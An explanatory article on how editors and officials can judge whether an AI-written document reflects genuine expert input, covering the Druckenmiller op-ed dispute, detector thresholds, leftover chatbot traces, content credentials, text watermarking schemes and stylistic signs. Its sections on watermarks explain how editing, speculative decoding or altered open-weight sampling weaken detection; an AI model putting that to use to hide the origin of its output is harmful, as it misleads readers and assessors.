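# How to tell whether an AI-generated document reflects real expert input

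## What "expert input" means when a model wrote the words

Expert input is what a specialist adds to the substance of a document by supplying, choosing, checking, correcting or rejecting its claims. Readers used to infer some of it from the writing itself, because thirty competent pages on drainage usually took somebody who knew about drainage. A language model can now write such pages from a one-line request, and specialists use the same models to write up what they know. An editor or official who receives a model-written document therefore cannot tell from the prose alone whether a specialist worked on it. Ways to find out include detection software, fact-checking, drafting records and questions to the author, which do not all test for the same thing.

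### The Druckenmiller op-ed

On 24 August 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* published "Let the Bond Market Speak", an opinion column in which the investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for intervening to hold down yields on US government bonds. Readers ran the column through Pangram, a commercial detector (software that estimates from a text alone whether a model wrote it), and the economist Claudia Sahm posted a result of 100 percent AI. "Of course I used AI", Druckenmiller said the next day, according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He compared it to using a calculator, but denied that a model had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

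Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's editorial page, defended the column on other grounds. He cared whether a piece "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*, reported for *The Washington Post* that the Journal found no breach of its policies and added no disclosure for readers. Later that week, in a column excerpted by Roush (2026) in *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, Gigot wrote that Druckenmiller had probably had help from his staff with earlier pieces and had used AI this time, but "in each case the ideas were his".

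The claim about the words rested on a detector result and the author's own admission. The claim about the ideas rested on Druckenmiller's word and on Gigot's knowledge of him. Gigot wrote that decades of experience had formed Druckenmiller's views, but he offered no chat logs or other evidence from the writing process. According to To Vima's summary of his column, he also doubted that editors should question contributors about how they had used a chatbot. Druckenmiller's reputation is some evidence, since someone with decades in financial markets probably does hold the view he signed and would probably have caught a gross error in it. But it is much better evidence that he believes the argument than that he thought of it, because a person can sincerely endorse an argument that a model proposed ten minutes earlier. His honest recollection would not settle the question either. *Who Asked for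 This?* (2026), a paper on recording the history of AI-assisted writing, cites research finding that people later misremember whether ideas came from themselves or from an AI, especially when both contributed to the work.

Some weeks later, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) reported in *IDEALENS* that their detector, which looks for AI ideas rather than AI wording, had flagged the column's ideas too, with a probability of 98.3% against a cut-off of 86.3%. They call this a model prediction, not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller worked. Readers are left weighing Druckenmiller's reputation against a statistical estimate, because any records that could settle the question are private.

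The *Financial Times* handled a similar case the other way that same month. It added a note to a tariff column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, stating that AI had condensed a longer draft before submission and that the paper's code prohibits AI in the writing process. The longer draft is at least some sign that the argument existed before AI condensed it, though the note did not explain how that draft came about. The *Financial Times* was judging how the author had produced the text, while the Journal was judging whose argument it was.

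Prose provenance is who wrote a document's words, and idea provenance is who decided its claims, evidence and organisation. A separate question is whether anyone competent checked the result and stands behind it. Gigot came close to this question when he spoke of standing and credibility, but standing is a reason to expect competent checking and doesn't show that any took place.

### Four combinations of words and ideas

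Suppose a riverside town needs a policy on which roads to close in a flood. The town employs a drainage engineer and a clerk who knows nothing about drainage. Either might produce the policy, with or without a model.

| | Human words | AI words |
|---|---|---|
| **Human ideas** | The engineer works out when each road should close and writes the policy herself. | The engineer dictates the closing levels and her reasons, and a model turns the notes into a policy. |
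| **AI ideas** | The clerk asks a model what such a policy should contain, then writes it up in his own sentences. | The clerk asks a model for a flood policy and circulates what comes back. |

A detector that works on wording should flag the right-hand column and pass the left. It would flag the policy the engineer dictated and clear the one the clerk rewrote. That is the opposite of what a reader needs when checking whether the closing levels came from someone who understands the river.

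A document in any of the four cells may or may not have been competently checked. The engineer might take the clerk's fully model-written policy, compare every closing level with ten years of river readings, find that the levels hold, and sign. The policy would then have expert input, even though its words and ideas were the model's. Or the clerk might write the whole policy unaided, on a hunch that the north side drains faster. Its words and ideas would be human, but no expert would have contributed. So even a correct finding that a document's ideas are human leaves open whether the person knew the subject.

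Most real documents are also more mixed than the table shows. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, took peer reviews that people had written by 2021, before capable chatbots were widespread, and had three models rework them. A further model pass then judged whether the point in each sentence came from the human original. When GPT-4o expanded a handful of human criticisms into a full review, 68.8% of the sentences were hybrids, in which the person supplied part of the point and the model developed the rest. Even when the models were told only to paraphrase, between 5.5% and 8.8% of sentences, depending on the model, made a point with no support in the original. Some of these may be misjudgments by the model that checked them. Still, an author who truthfully reports using a model "only to polish" may have let in claims that are not their own.

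### What an expert can add, and what remains visible

Supplied facts are the easiest form of expert input to see. Say the engineer knows that the gauge under the old bridge lags the river by forty minutes. If nobody has published this, a model working from the task description can't supply it, and once it is in the policy, any reader can find it and test it. Zou and colleagues measured something close to this. They found that 28.0% of the points that originated with human reviewers brought in knowledge from outside the paper under review, against 2.7% of the points that originated with a model. Independent judgement accounted for 28.9% of the human points and 11.1% of the model's. The model's points were mostly generic to the field (44.5%) or already explicit in the paper (38.6%). The humans reviewed for scientific conferences, mainly in machine learning, so they were close to experts in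 a way that town clerks would not be. A specific detail shows knowledge only if it is correct, since models and careless people can both invent one.

An expert's choice of approach is harder to detect in the document. The engineer may decide to close roads based on the rainfall forecast, because the underpass is already full by the time the gauge reading changes. The policy will show that choice and perhaps her reason, but not the options she rejected. It also won't show who made the choice, since a model might have suggested the same thing.

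Corrections are even harder to detect. If a model's draft closes the underpass at 1.8 metres and the engineer changes this to 1.2, the final text looks the same as one that was right from the start. Readers can see her contribution only by comparing the final text with an earlier draft or with a baseline draft, which a model writes from the task description alone.

The finished text doesn't show which claims an expert rejected. The suggestions Druckenmiller turned down don't appear in his column, so a reader can't use it to confirm or refute his account. This is a problem for assessors because, as models get better at drafting, more of a specialist's work may consist of deleting things.

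When an engineer signs off on a policy, readers have a named person to question and hold responsible. That is useful, but the signature looks the same whether the engineer spent two days on the policy or never opened the file.

Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, offers a thought experiment. One researcher has a model construct an argument and accepts it uncritically. Another develops and tests the same argument through long dialogue with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up, and both get identical wording. No analysis of that wording can distinguish the two cases. Two such histories would seldom produce exactly the same text, but the example proves that a text need not contain the information an assessor is looking for.

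*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI-text detection, includes an account of how it was written. Schnell, a mathematical scientist at the University of Michigan, asked a model whether anyone could ever identify an AI-written essay with certainty. The model connected the question to statistical decision theory, proposed early structures and titles, suggested literature and drafted portions of the text. Schnell chose the problem and the audience, and decided to keep one well-known study but present counter-evidence alongside it. He checked the literature, corrected mathematical and conceptual errors, removed claims he judged inaccurate, rewrote most sections and took responsibility for the result. His contributions include nearly every form of expert input. Without this account, a reader could not tell from the paper's argument which errors the model had made,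 or whether it had made any.

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) suggests that authors record contributions segment by segment, with separate entries for generation, evaluation and control, among others. Checking would then be recorded even where it changed no words.

### How a model writes, and how a detector scores the result

Most detection methods start from the way models produce text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model continuing "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08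 to "that". If it picks "all", it computes new probabilities for the next word, and "the" now gets 0.77.

The same probabilities can score a text that already exists, whoever wrote it. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it in its place:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and less likely tokens have higher surprisals. In the example, "all" has a surprisal of 1.18 bits, while "that" would have had 3.64. Perplexity summarises a whole passage. It is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal (or *e* to that power, with natural logarithms). *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a perplexity of *k* means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among *k* equally likely options. For the two words "all the", the surprisals are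 1.18 and 0.38, the average is 0.78, and the perplexity is about 1.7. A passage in which every token had a probability of 0.08 would have a perplexity of 12.5.

Since models favour probable tokens, their text tends to score low on surprisal. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) used an older model, GPT-2, to score 200 human essays and 200 by GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's essays clustered at lower average surprisal and varied less. On older test collections, *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that the median perplexity of model text was between 0.24 and 0.45 times that of human text. These are only tendencies, and human and model scores overlap a lot. Schnell points out that people writing in a second language, or in a technical field with standard formulations, also produce predictable prose. Surprisal doesn't measure expertise either, because a wrong figure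 for the river level can be just as improbable to a model as a correct but unpublished one.

A detector turns features like these, or patterns learned from labelled examples, into a score, and it flags a document if the score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. The detection rate is the share of AI-written documents that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written documents that it flags. Both rates depend on what the testers counted as AI-written. For example, testers could label a policy that an engineer dictated and a model worded as either AI-written or human-written.

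In an illustrative set of ten documents, the five written by humans score 8, 15, 31, 62 and 84 out of 100, and the five written by AI score 47, 71, 88, 93 and 99.

| Threshold | AI-written documents flagged | Detection rate | Human-written documents flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 70 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 85 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

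Every row uses the same detector. Raising the threshold flags fewer human-written documents but misses more AI-written ones. No threshold classifies all ten documents correctly, because one of the AI-written documents scores lower than two of the human-written ones. An advertised detection rate or false-positive rate therefore means little without the other at the same threshold.

Developers often set a detector's threshold by fixing the false-positive rate first. Rajendhran and colleagues ran their detector on a large set of documents labelled human-written and chose the threshold that would flag only 1% of them. That threshold was 86.3%, which Druckenmiller's column exceeded. The chance that a flagged document is AI work also depends on the base rate, meaning how common such work is among the documents being judged, so a 1% false-positive rate does not make that chance 99%.

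## Looking for watermarks, credentials and leftover traces

Some documents contain marks left by a model, a chatbot's interface or the author's software that indicate where the text came from. An assessor can check for several of these in a few minutes with an ordinary text search, so it makes sense to start there. Detecting others requires special software, and detecting the most informative ones requires the cooperation of the company that runs the model.

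### Leftover traces

The most obvious trace is a sentence that a chatbot addressed to its user. In 2024 the journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* published a battery paper whose introduction began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Unless the author is quoting a chatbot, a phrase like that is close to proof that somebody pasted in a model's output. It also suggests that nobody checked the paper carefully, because the authors, reviewers and editors all seem to have missed the first line. It doesn't show that the authors invented their experiments, since chemists who ran real tests may still ask a chatbot for an introduction.

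ChatGPT also leaves traces in links. It adds a tracking tag, "utm_source", to many of the links it supplies, so that site owners can see where their visitors came from. A tag naming ChatGPT shows that somebody got the link there, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the text. A person who found the page through ChatGPT, read it and wrote every word herself would leave the same tag if she copied the address.

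Stray citation markup is better evidence of where the wording came from. ChatGPT's interface turns internal reference codes into clickable citations, and copying sometimes picks up the raw codes, which contain strings such as "oaicite" or "turn0search0". Whoever copies the codes has usually copied the sentences around them too, but an author may have pasted a chatbot's summary into her notes, rewritten the summary and overlooked the code. Asterisks around words and hash signs before headings are much weaker signs, because they belong to Markdown, a formatting style that chatbots often use but that programmers and note-taking apps use as well. Unusual invisible spaces are also weak evidence, because web pages, word processors and French typography all produce them.

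File metadata is the information that software stores about a file. A Word document typically records an author name, the last person to save it, some dates and the total editing time, and a PDF usually names the program that made it. Suppose the town's flood policy runs to thirty pages and the Word file records four minutes of editing. Somebody probably pasted the text in, possibly from a chatbot, but possibly from a Google Docs file that the engineer had worked on for a month. An author field reading "python-docx" shows that a program assembled the file with a common software library. Chatbots can make Word files that way, but so can an office system that fills in standard reports. Metadata is also easy to edit, and converting a file often resets it. A revision history is more informative, though an assessor usually has to ask for it.

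Anyone who rereads a document with modest care will remove the chatbot phrases and the codes, so a clean file is weak evidence of human writing. A hurried engineer may leave in traces that a careful clerk who knows nothing about drainage would remove.

### Content credentials

Content credentials, which follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are a more reliable kind of metadata. The program that makes or changes a file records what it did and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It then signs the record and the hash with a private cryptographic key. A checking tool verifies the signature and recomputes the hash. If both checks pass, the named company issued the record and nobody has altered the signed content since. The signature doesn't show whether anything in the document is true.

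Checking a file is free where a company offers a tool. Anthropic's web page *Check if a file was made with Claude* looks for credentials from Claude, the company's AI model, without uploading the file. A match means Claude may have made or processed the file. The tool does not identify who created the content, and it does not check text.

Credentials are of limited use for written documents. The C2PA standard allows them in PDF files, but a credential belongs to one file, and assessors seldom receive the file the chatbot made. If the clerk copies a policy from a chat window into Word and exports a PDF, the PDF will have no credential from the chatbot. Anthropic's examples of file types are all image formats. Credentials also get lost after a file is made, and OpenAI lists uploads, downloads, format changes and screenshots among the causes. A valid credential on a report is strong evidence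 that a given tool handled the file, but most reports will not have one.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark survives copying and pasting because it lies in the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known early scheme in 2023, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It changes how the software picks each token:

1. The software feeds the preceding token and a secret key into a function. The output looks random, but the same inputs always give the same output.
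2. The software uses that output to divide the whole vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ (gamma) of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. A different preceding token gives a different division.
3. It adds a small bonus to the model's raw score for every green token, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

In the textbook example from the previous section, the model continued "So long and thanks for" with "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) or "that" (0.08). Suppose that "the" and "that" are green and that the bonus is 1. The bonus multiplies the weight of each green token by about 2.72, and the software then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This raises the chance of a green token from 41% to 65%. A red token can still come up, so a single word can't prove whether the text is watermarked.

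The test needs the key but not the model. The detector goes through the text, rebuilds the green list at each position from the preceding token, and counts how many tokens are green. In a text of T tokens without the watermark, about γT will be green by luck. If g is the number actually found, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 140 of the tokens are green. An unmarked passage of that length would have about 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. So z = 40 / 7.07, which is about 5.7. Roughly one in 130 million unmarked passages would score that high.

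That figure assumes that each token is independent of the others, which is less true when text repeats. If a policy contains the phrase "the Council shall" fifty times, the same pairs of words would count fifty times. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *TextSeal2*, Meta's paper on its own watermark, by scoring each distinct combination of a token and its preceding words only once.

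### SynthID-Text

The green-list scheme distorts the model's probabilities. In the example above, it lowers the chance of "all" from 0.44 to 0.26. In 2024, Google DeepMind published a different method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* explains that schemes of this newer kind don't change the probabilities. They replace the random numbers used to pick each word with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding words.

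SynthID-Text does this by holding a tournament for every token. The software draws several candidates according to the model's ordinary probabilities, sometimes drawing the same word more than once. It uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. It then compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. It repeats this with the winners, using new scores each round, until only the word to be written is left. The scores are as likely to favour one word as another, so on average no word becomes more likely to be chosen. A detector with the key recomputes the scores of the words in a text and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance.

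The watermark's signal comes from choosing between different candidate words, as a single round with two candidates shows. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which describes a version of SynthID-Text, gives the example of a model choosing between "overcast" and "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". If each word has a probability of one half, the two candidates differ half the time, and the winner then has a three-quarters chance of scoring 1, because it scores 0 only if both do. Otherwise both candidates are the same word, which scores 1 half the time. Overall, the chosen word scores 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in unmarked text. If one word instead has a probability of 0.98, the candidates differ only about 4% of the time, and the 62.5% falls to 51%.

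The watermark only works where there is a choice between words. Anthropic points out that only one word can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so that word can't carry a watermark. A table of the water levels at which roads close would have the same problem.

### The EU's marking duty

Much recent watermarking is a response to European law. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that machines can read and detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply, under a 2026 amendment to the Act.

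The code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026, is one voluntary way to meet the duty. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the code with the Commission's guidelines, notes that the guidelines let a provider rely on a single technique if it works well enough, whereas the code requires both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The Commission reported that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Its list does not include xAI, Amazon or DeepSeek, but the Act binds providers in the EU market whether or not they sign.

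The duty does not cover very short text, Information Age reported. The Commission's final guidelines of 20 July also exempt AI translation as "standard editing", according to Revera's *Anthropic Adopts EU Practices on Labeling AI-Generated Content*.

Readers may instead find a visible label. Article 50(4) of the Act requires organisations to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They do not have to disclose this if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer does not have to know the subject, so a missing label is no evidence that an expert checked the text.

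### Who marks text, and who can test it

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) recorded a text watermark at Google but found none at Anthropic. OpenAI had developed a method but held it back, partly because it worried this would stigmatise people who write in English as a second language. By December 2026, all three companies were marking at least some text.

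Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the Claude models that carry the watermark, including some that predate the duty. OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026, and *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes where it applies. Google has marked text in its Gemini app since 2024. The clearest statement on whether it also marks text that developers obtain through its programming interface (API) is a reply in the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* The reply's writer first said that it doesn't, then confirmed that it does after checking with the team.

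| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Who can run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini app and web; API and AI Studio, according to the forum reply | Approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, as of November 2025 |
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models, worldwide, including through cloud partners | Eligible organisations such as regulators, media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational bodies, and some businesses |
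| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, phased in from October 2026; API text anywhere if the customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Google has since opened its SynthID Detector to everyone, but Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes it as a tool for images, video and audio. Ordinary readers who ran Druckenmiller's column through Pangram in August could not have run any of the tests in the table. An editor or a university has a better chance of running them, but would have to apply to each company separately.

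Companies restrict access to their tests partly because the tests make errors. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues describe a compromise in which a watermark has two keys. The provider can publish one key so that anybody can run a weaker test, and keep the other for a full test. Meta has released the code for its watermarks, and Mistral published its own method on 2 December 2026.

### Length, editing and missing marks

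In good conditions, with the false-positive rate set at 1%, the textGrain detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Rijo. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to word things.

Editing makes a watermark much harder to detect. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, interviewed Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper, for *China Science Daily* and reported results for 400-token passages. The detector caught 92% of the passages when they were unedited, 66% after a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms, and 17% after a quarter were replaced.

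The green-list example helps explain the steep fall. Suppose an editor replaces a random quarter of the 200 tokens. Each replacement removes the signal at its own position and disrupts it at the next, because the detector uses the preceding token to rebuild the green list. Only 56% of positions survive (0.75 × 0.75), and z drops from 5.7 to about 3.2. If the list depended on the four preceding tokens, only 24% of positions would survive, and z would be about 1.3, a score that nearly one in ten unwatermarked passages reaches.

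Edits confined to one part of a document do less damage to the watermark. If the engineer rewrites only the underpass chapter of a model's draft, the other chapters keep their signal. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that can find the watermarked passages in a document that mixes human and AI text. An assessor could use such a tool to see which chapters to ask about.

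Watermark detection also depends on how a company runs its model. Many providers speed up writing with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested several watermarks on an open model, using 200-token answers and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When they turned on speculative decoding, SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 89% to 50%, while their own scheme's fell from 91% to 89%. A competitor made these measurements, and Google's live system may do better. OpenAI, Meta and Mistral have each published comparisons in which their own method comes out level or ahead, so an assessor should look for the detection rate for the specific product and kind of document being assessed.

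Each additional watermark test raises the chance of a false positive. If an assessor tests one human-written document against five companies' watermarks, and each test has a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 5%.

A negative result is much harder to use, because a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, or even rule out Claude or ChatGPT. The author may have used a model that predates marking, or used ChatGPT in a country outside the EU, where OpenAI does not watermark by default. Six of the older Claude models on Anthropic's list may fail to mark text reliably when a developer changes certain sampling settings. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a larger gap. Schemes like those above work in the software that picks the tokens, and a person who runs the model on their own computer can change that software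 to leave the watermark out.

### What a positive result establishes

A positive watermark test on a long passage is good evidence that a particular company's model chose many of the words. It can refute an author's claim that no AI was used on the text, and it is stronger evidence than a resemblance to AI style because the watermark depends on a secret key. However, it only shows where the wording came from. Anthropic says the test can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Li similarly says that textGrain can't show what share of a passage came from a person.

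Light proofreading may leave too few of the model's words in a document for a watermark to be detected. In a translation, the model chooses every word, so Claude watermarks translations even though the EU guidelines exempt them from the marking duty. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that releases written by people could end up watermarked if press officers use Claude to clean them up or translate them.

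Suppose the town's engineer works out every closing level herself, writes the policy in Dutch and has Claude translate it into English. The English version would probably test positive throughout, although every idea in it is hers. A policy that Claude wrote from a one-line request would give the same result, whether or not she had checked it.

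## Reading for style and structure

Most documents have no usable mark of origin, so an assessor has to go by the writing. People who read a lot of model output learn to recognise it, and linguists have measured many of the habits they notice. These habits are evidence of who or what wrote the text, but not of where its ideas came from.

### What readers look for

The most careful measurements come from *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). The researchers gave models the first 500 words or so of each of 8,290 human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They compared each continuation with what the human author had written next, which kept topic and genre roughly the same.

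Vocabulary is the most familiar sign. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "tapestry" more than 150 times as often as the human writers did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. Such words are unremarkable in a novel but look odd in a flood policy that promises to protect "the intricate tapestry of our riverside community". Models also use a smaller range of words and phrases than people do, according to *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), and repeat favourites such as "one of the most".

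Sentence patterns are harder to notice and probably harder to edit out. GPT-4o added "-ing" clauses to its sentences at 5.3 times the human rate and used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, like "implementation") at 2.1 times. A policy with both habits might read, "The Council will support the implementation of closures, ensuring public safety and enhancing resilience." That leaves out who closes which road and when, unlike "The duty officer reads the bridge gauge every hour and closes Mill Lane at 1.2 metres." Experienced readers also look for "not only... but also" and for lists that always have three items. In his annotated reading list *LLM style*, Reinhart describes newer work by Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), who found that models give inanimate subjects verbs that suit people, and that most also pile up nouns in conversation. An example of both patterns is "The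 road closure decision framework anticipates driver needs."

These habits seem to come from a late stage of training. Reinhart and colleagues compared Llama 3 base models, which only continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which Meta had trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The base models used most features at close to human rates, but the tuned models did not. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

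Readers notice uniformity across a whole document. Each section of a town's flood policy might open with a sentence on why its topic matters, give three bullet points of similar length and close with "Together, these measures will build a safer, more resilient town." An engineer's own draft would probably spend four pages on the underpass, because it floods, and one line on the car park.

Stance is a writer's attitude towards the subject and the reader. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays people wrote with a model contained half as many pronouns as essays they wrote alone, largely because first-person experience dropped out. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, which volunteer editors compiled from thousands of examples, lists editorial phrases such as "it's important to note". A model might write "It is important to note that flooding presents significant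 challenges for road users", where an engineer would write "We lost a van in the underpass in 2019, so we now close it on the forecast."

The engineer's sentence contains a date and an event that someone could check, and polishing can remove such details. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that models asked to improve human-written papers often removed references, along with their dates. A specialist who has a model tidy her draft may therefore lose some of the best evidence that she wrote it.

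### Formal genres share the signs

Council policies were impersonal and full of abstract nouns and bullet points long before chatbots. Measurements suggest that style separates human and model text less well in formal genres. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* reports that, given one human and one model scientific text picked at random, style features ranked them correctly about 65% of the time (an AUC of 0.65), compared with 50% for guessing. Reinhart and colleagues separated human text from one model's text with 93% to 98% accuracy on their mixed collections, but accuracy fell sharply when they applied the same classifiers to academic abstracts. A different model, GPT-3.5, had written the abstracts, so genre may not account for the whole drop.

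Even on familiar genres, a classifier for telling humans and six models apart attributed 9.8% of the human texts to a model. At that rate, an official who checked 100 human-written policies would wrongly suspect about ten of being AI-generated.

Wikipedia's editors built their list of signs for Wikipedia articles. They warn that some signs may not apply elsewhere, and that people also write this way, since models learned from human text. Wikipedia allows quick deletion of unreviewed model-written pages based on the most objective signs, but the guide describes the rest as "not sufficient on their own". It also asks editors not to simply remove the signs, because the real problem may be in the content, and tidying the prose makes it harder to find.

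Looking for several signs together helps less than one would expect when the document is a policy, although this is the usual advice, which The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* also reports. Abstract nouns, few pronouns and stock phrases tend to occur together in bureaucratic prose, so someone who finds all three may have learned only that the document is bureaucratic.

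A better approach is to compare the document with others of the same kind. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compared the difference between model and human style with the difference between two successive passages by the same person. An assessor can make a similar comparison informally by reading policies that the council issued before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the 2019 policy also "ensures timely closures", the phrase is weak evidence of who wrote the new one. A sudden change of style is stronger evidence, though a new clerk could also cause it.

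### Counting words across millions of documents

Word counts can show that models have touched a large body of writing even when nobody can say which documents. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. They worked with 15.1 million biomedical abstracts and, for each word, the share of each year's abstracts that contained it. To estimate what 2024 would have looked like without chatbots, they extended the trend from 2021 to 2022 by two more years:

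expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word had been declining, the projection used its 2022 share. The projection left out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected that year's abstracts. The excess is the observed share minus the expected share. For "potential", the excess was 5.2 percentage points, which suggests that at least 5.2% of abstracts had gone through a model.

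Kobak and colleagues got a higher estimate by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. Ten common words, including "crucial", "notably" and "within", gave an excess of 13.4 percentage points, and a separate set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6. They averaged the two to get 13.5%, which is a lower bound because a model can rework an abstract without using any of the chosen words. Estimates exceeded 40% in some groups of papers.

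The bound is valid only if models caused the excess, which the historical record supports. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projection by even one percentage point. The pandemic then pushed up words like "lockdown", which describe a subject. The words that jumped in 2024 were nearly all style words, two-thirds of them verbs, and no new disease or technique explains the sudden rise of "showcasing".

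Such a result can't show whether a model was used on a particular document. Suppose that councils publish 1,000 policies a year. "Crucial" appears in 10% of them in 2021 and 11% in 2022, so the projection for 2024 is 13%, but the observed figure is 20%. The excess is 7 points, so models were probably used on at least 70 policies. But about 130 of the 200 policies containing "crucial" would have been expected to contain it anyway, and a model may have written any number of the other 800 without using the word.

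Rare words are stronger evidence. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected, so roughly 27 of every 28 abstracts containing it were above the trend. An editor would have been right to suspect AI use in a biomedical abstract from 2024 that contained the word. But the editor couldn't tell from the count which abstracts would have used it anyway, or whether a model wrote an abstract or corrected its English. The ratio also holds only for that year and field.

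The method also can't distinguish authors who used a model from authors who picked up the word by reading other people's model-assisted prose. Kobak and colleagues think borrowing is a much smaller and slower effect, which seems plausible for 2024, but that assumption becomes less safe as people spend more years reading model output. Some writers may instead be avoiding words that have come to look like AI. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) studied how people's language changes when they do this.

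Recent counts of words associated with ChatGPT show different trends. According to *LLM style*, Mak and Walasek (2025) examined 4,820 reports by British psychology students and found that eight of these words rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, then fell in 2025. Siler (2026) counted a longer list of such words in 7.3 million academic articles and found that their use was still increasing through 2025. The students may have switched models, edited more carefully or stopped using chatbots, but word counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

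### How well people can tell

Untrained readers can barely tell AI-generated text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether people or models had written short self-descriptions, and were right 50% to 52% of the time. Training readers on an older model's output raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports 2,318 judgments of news texts by 1,054 people, who rated human and model text almost the same.

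Knowing the subject or the genre doesn't seem to help readers much in recognising AI-written text. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study by Fiedler and Döpke (2025) in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human-written ones. The town's drainage engineer may be excellent at finding a wrong closing level but no better than the clerk at recognising AI-written prose.

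Practice with models makes readers much better at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine readers to judge non-fiction articles. Half the articles came from American publications such as the Associated Press and *Scientific American*, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four readers who did not use chatbots for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, and they were confident throughout. Five who often used chatbots for editing or copywriting caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, without any training or feedback.

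Those five judged 300 articles in all, half of them written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Their majority vote was wrong about one article, which a model had written. It mislabeled none of the 150 human articles, though a sample of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 2%.

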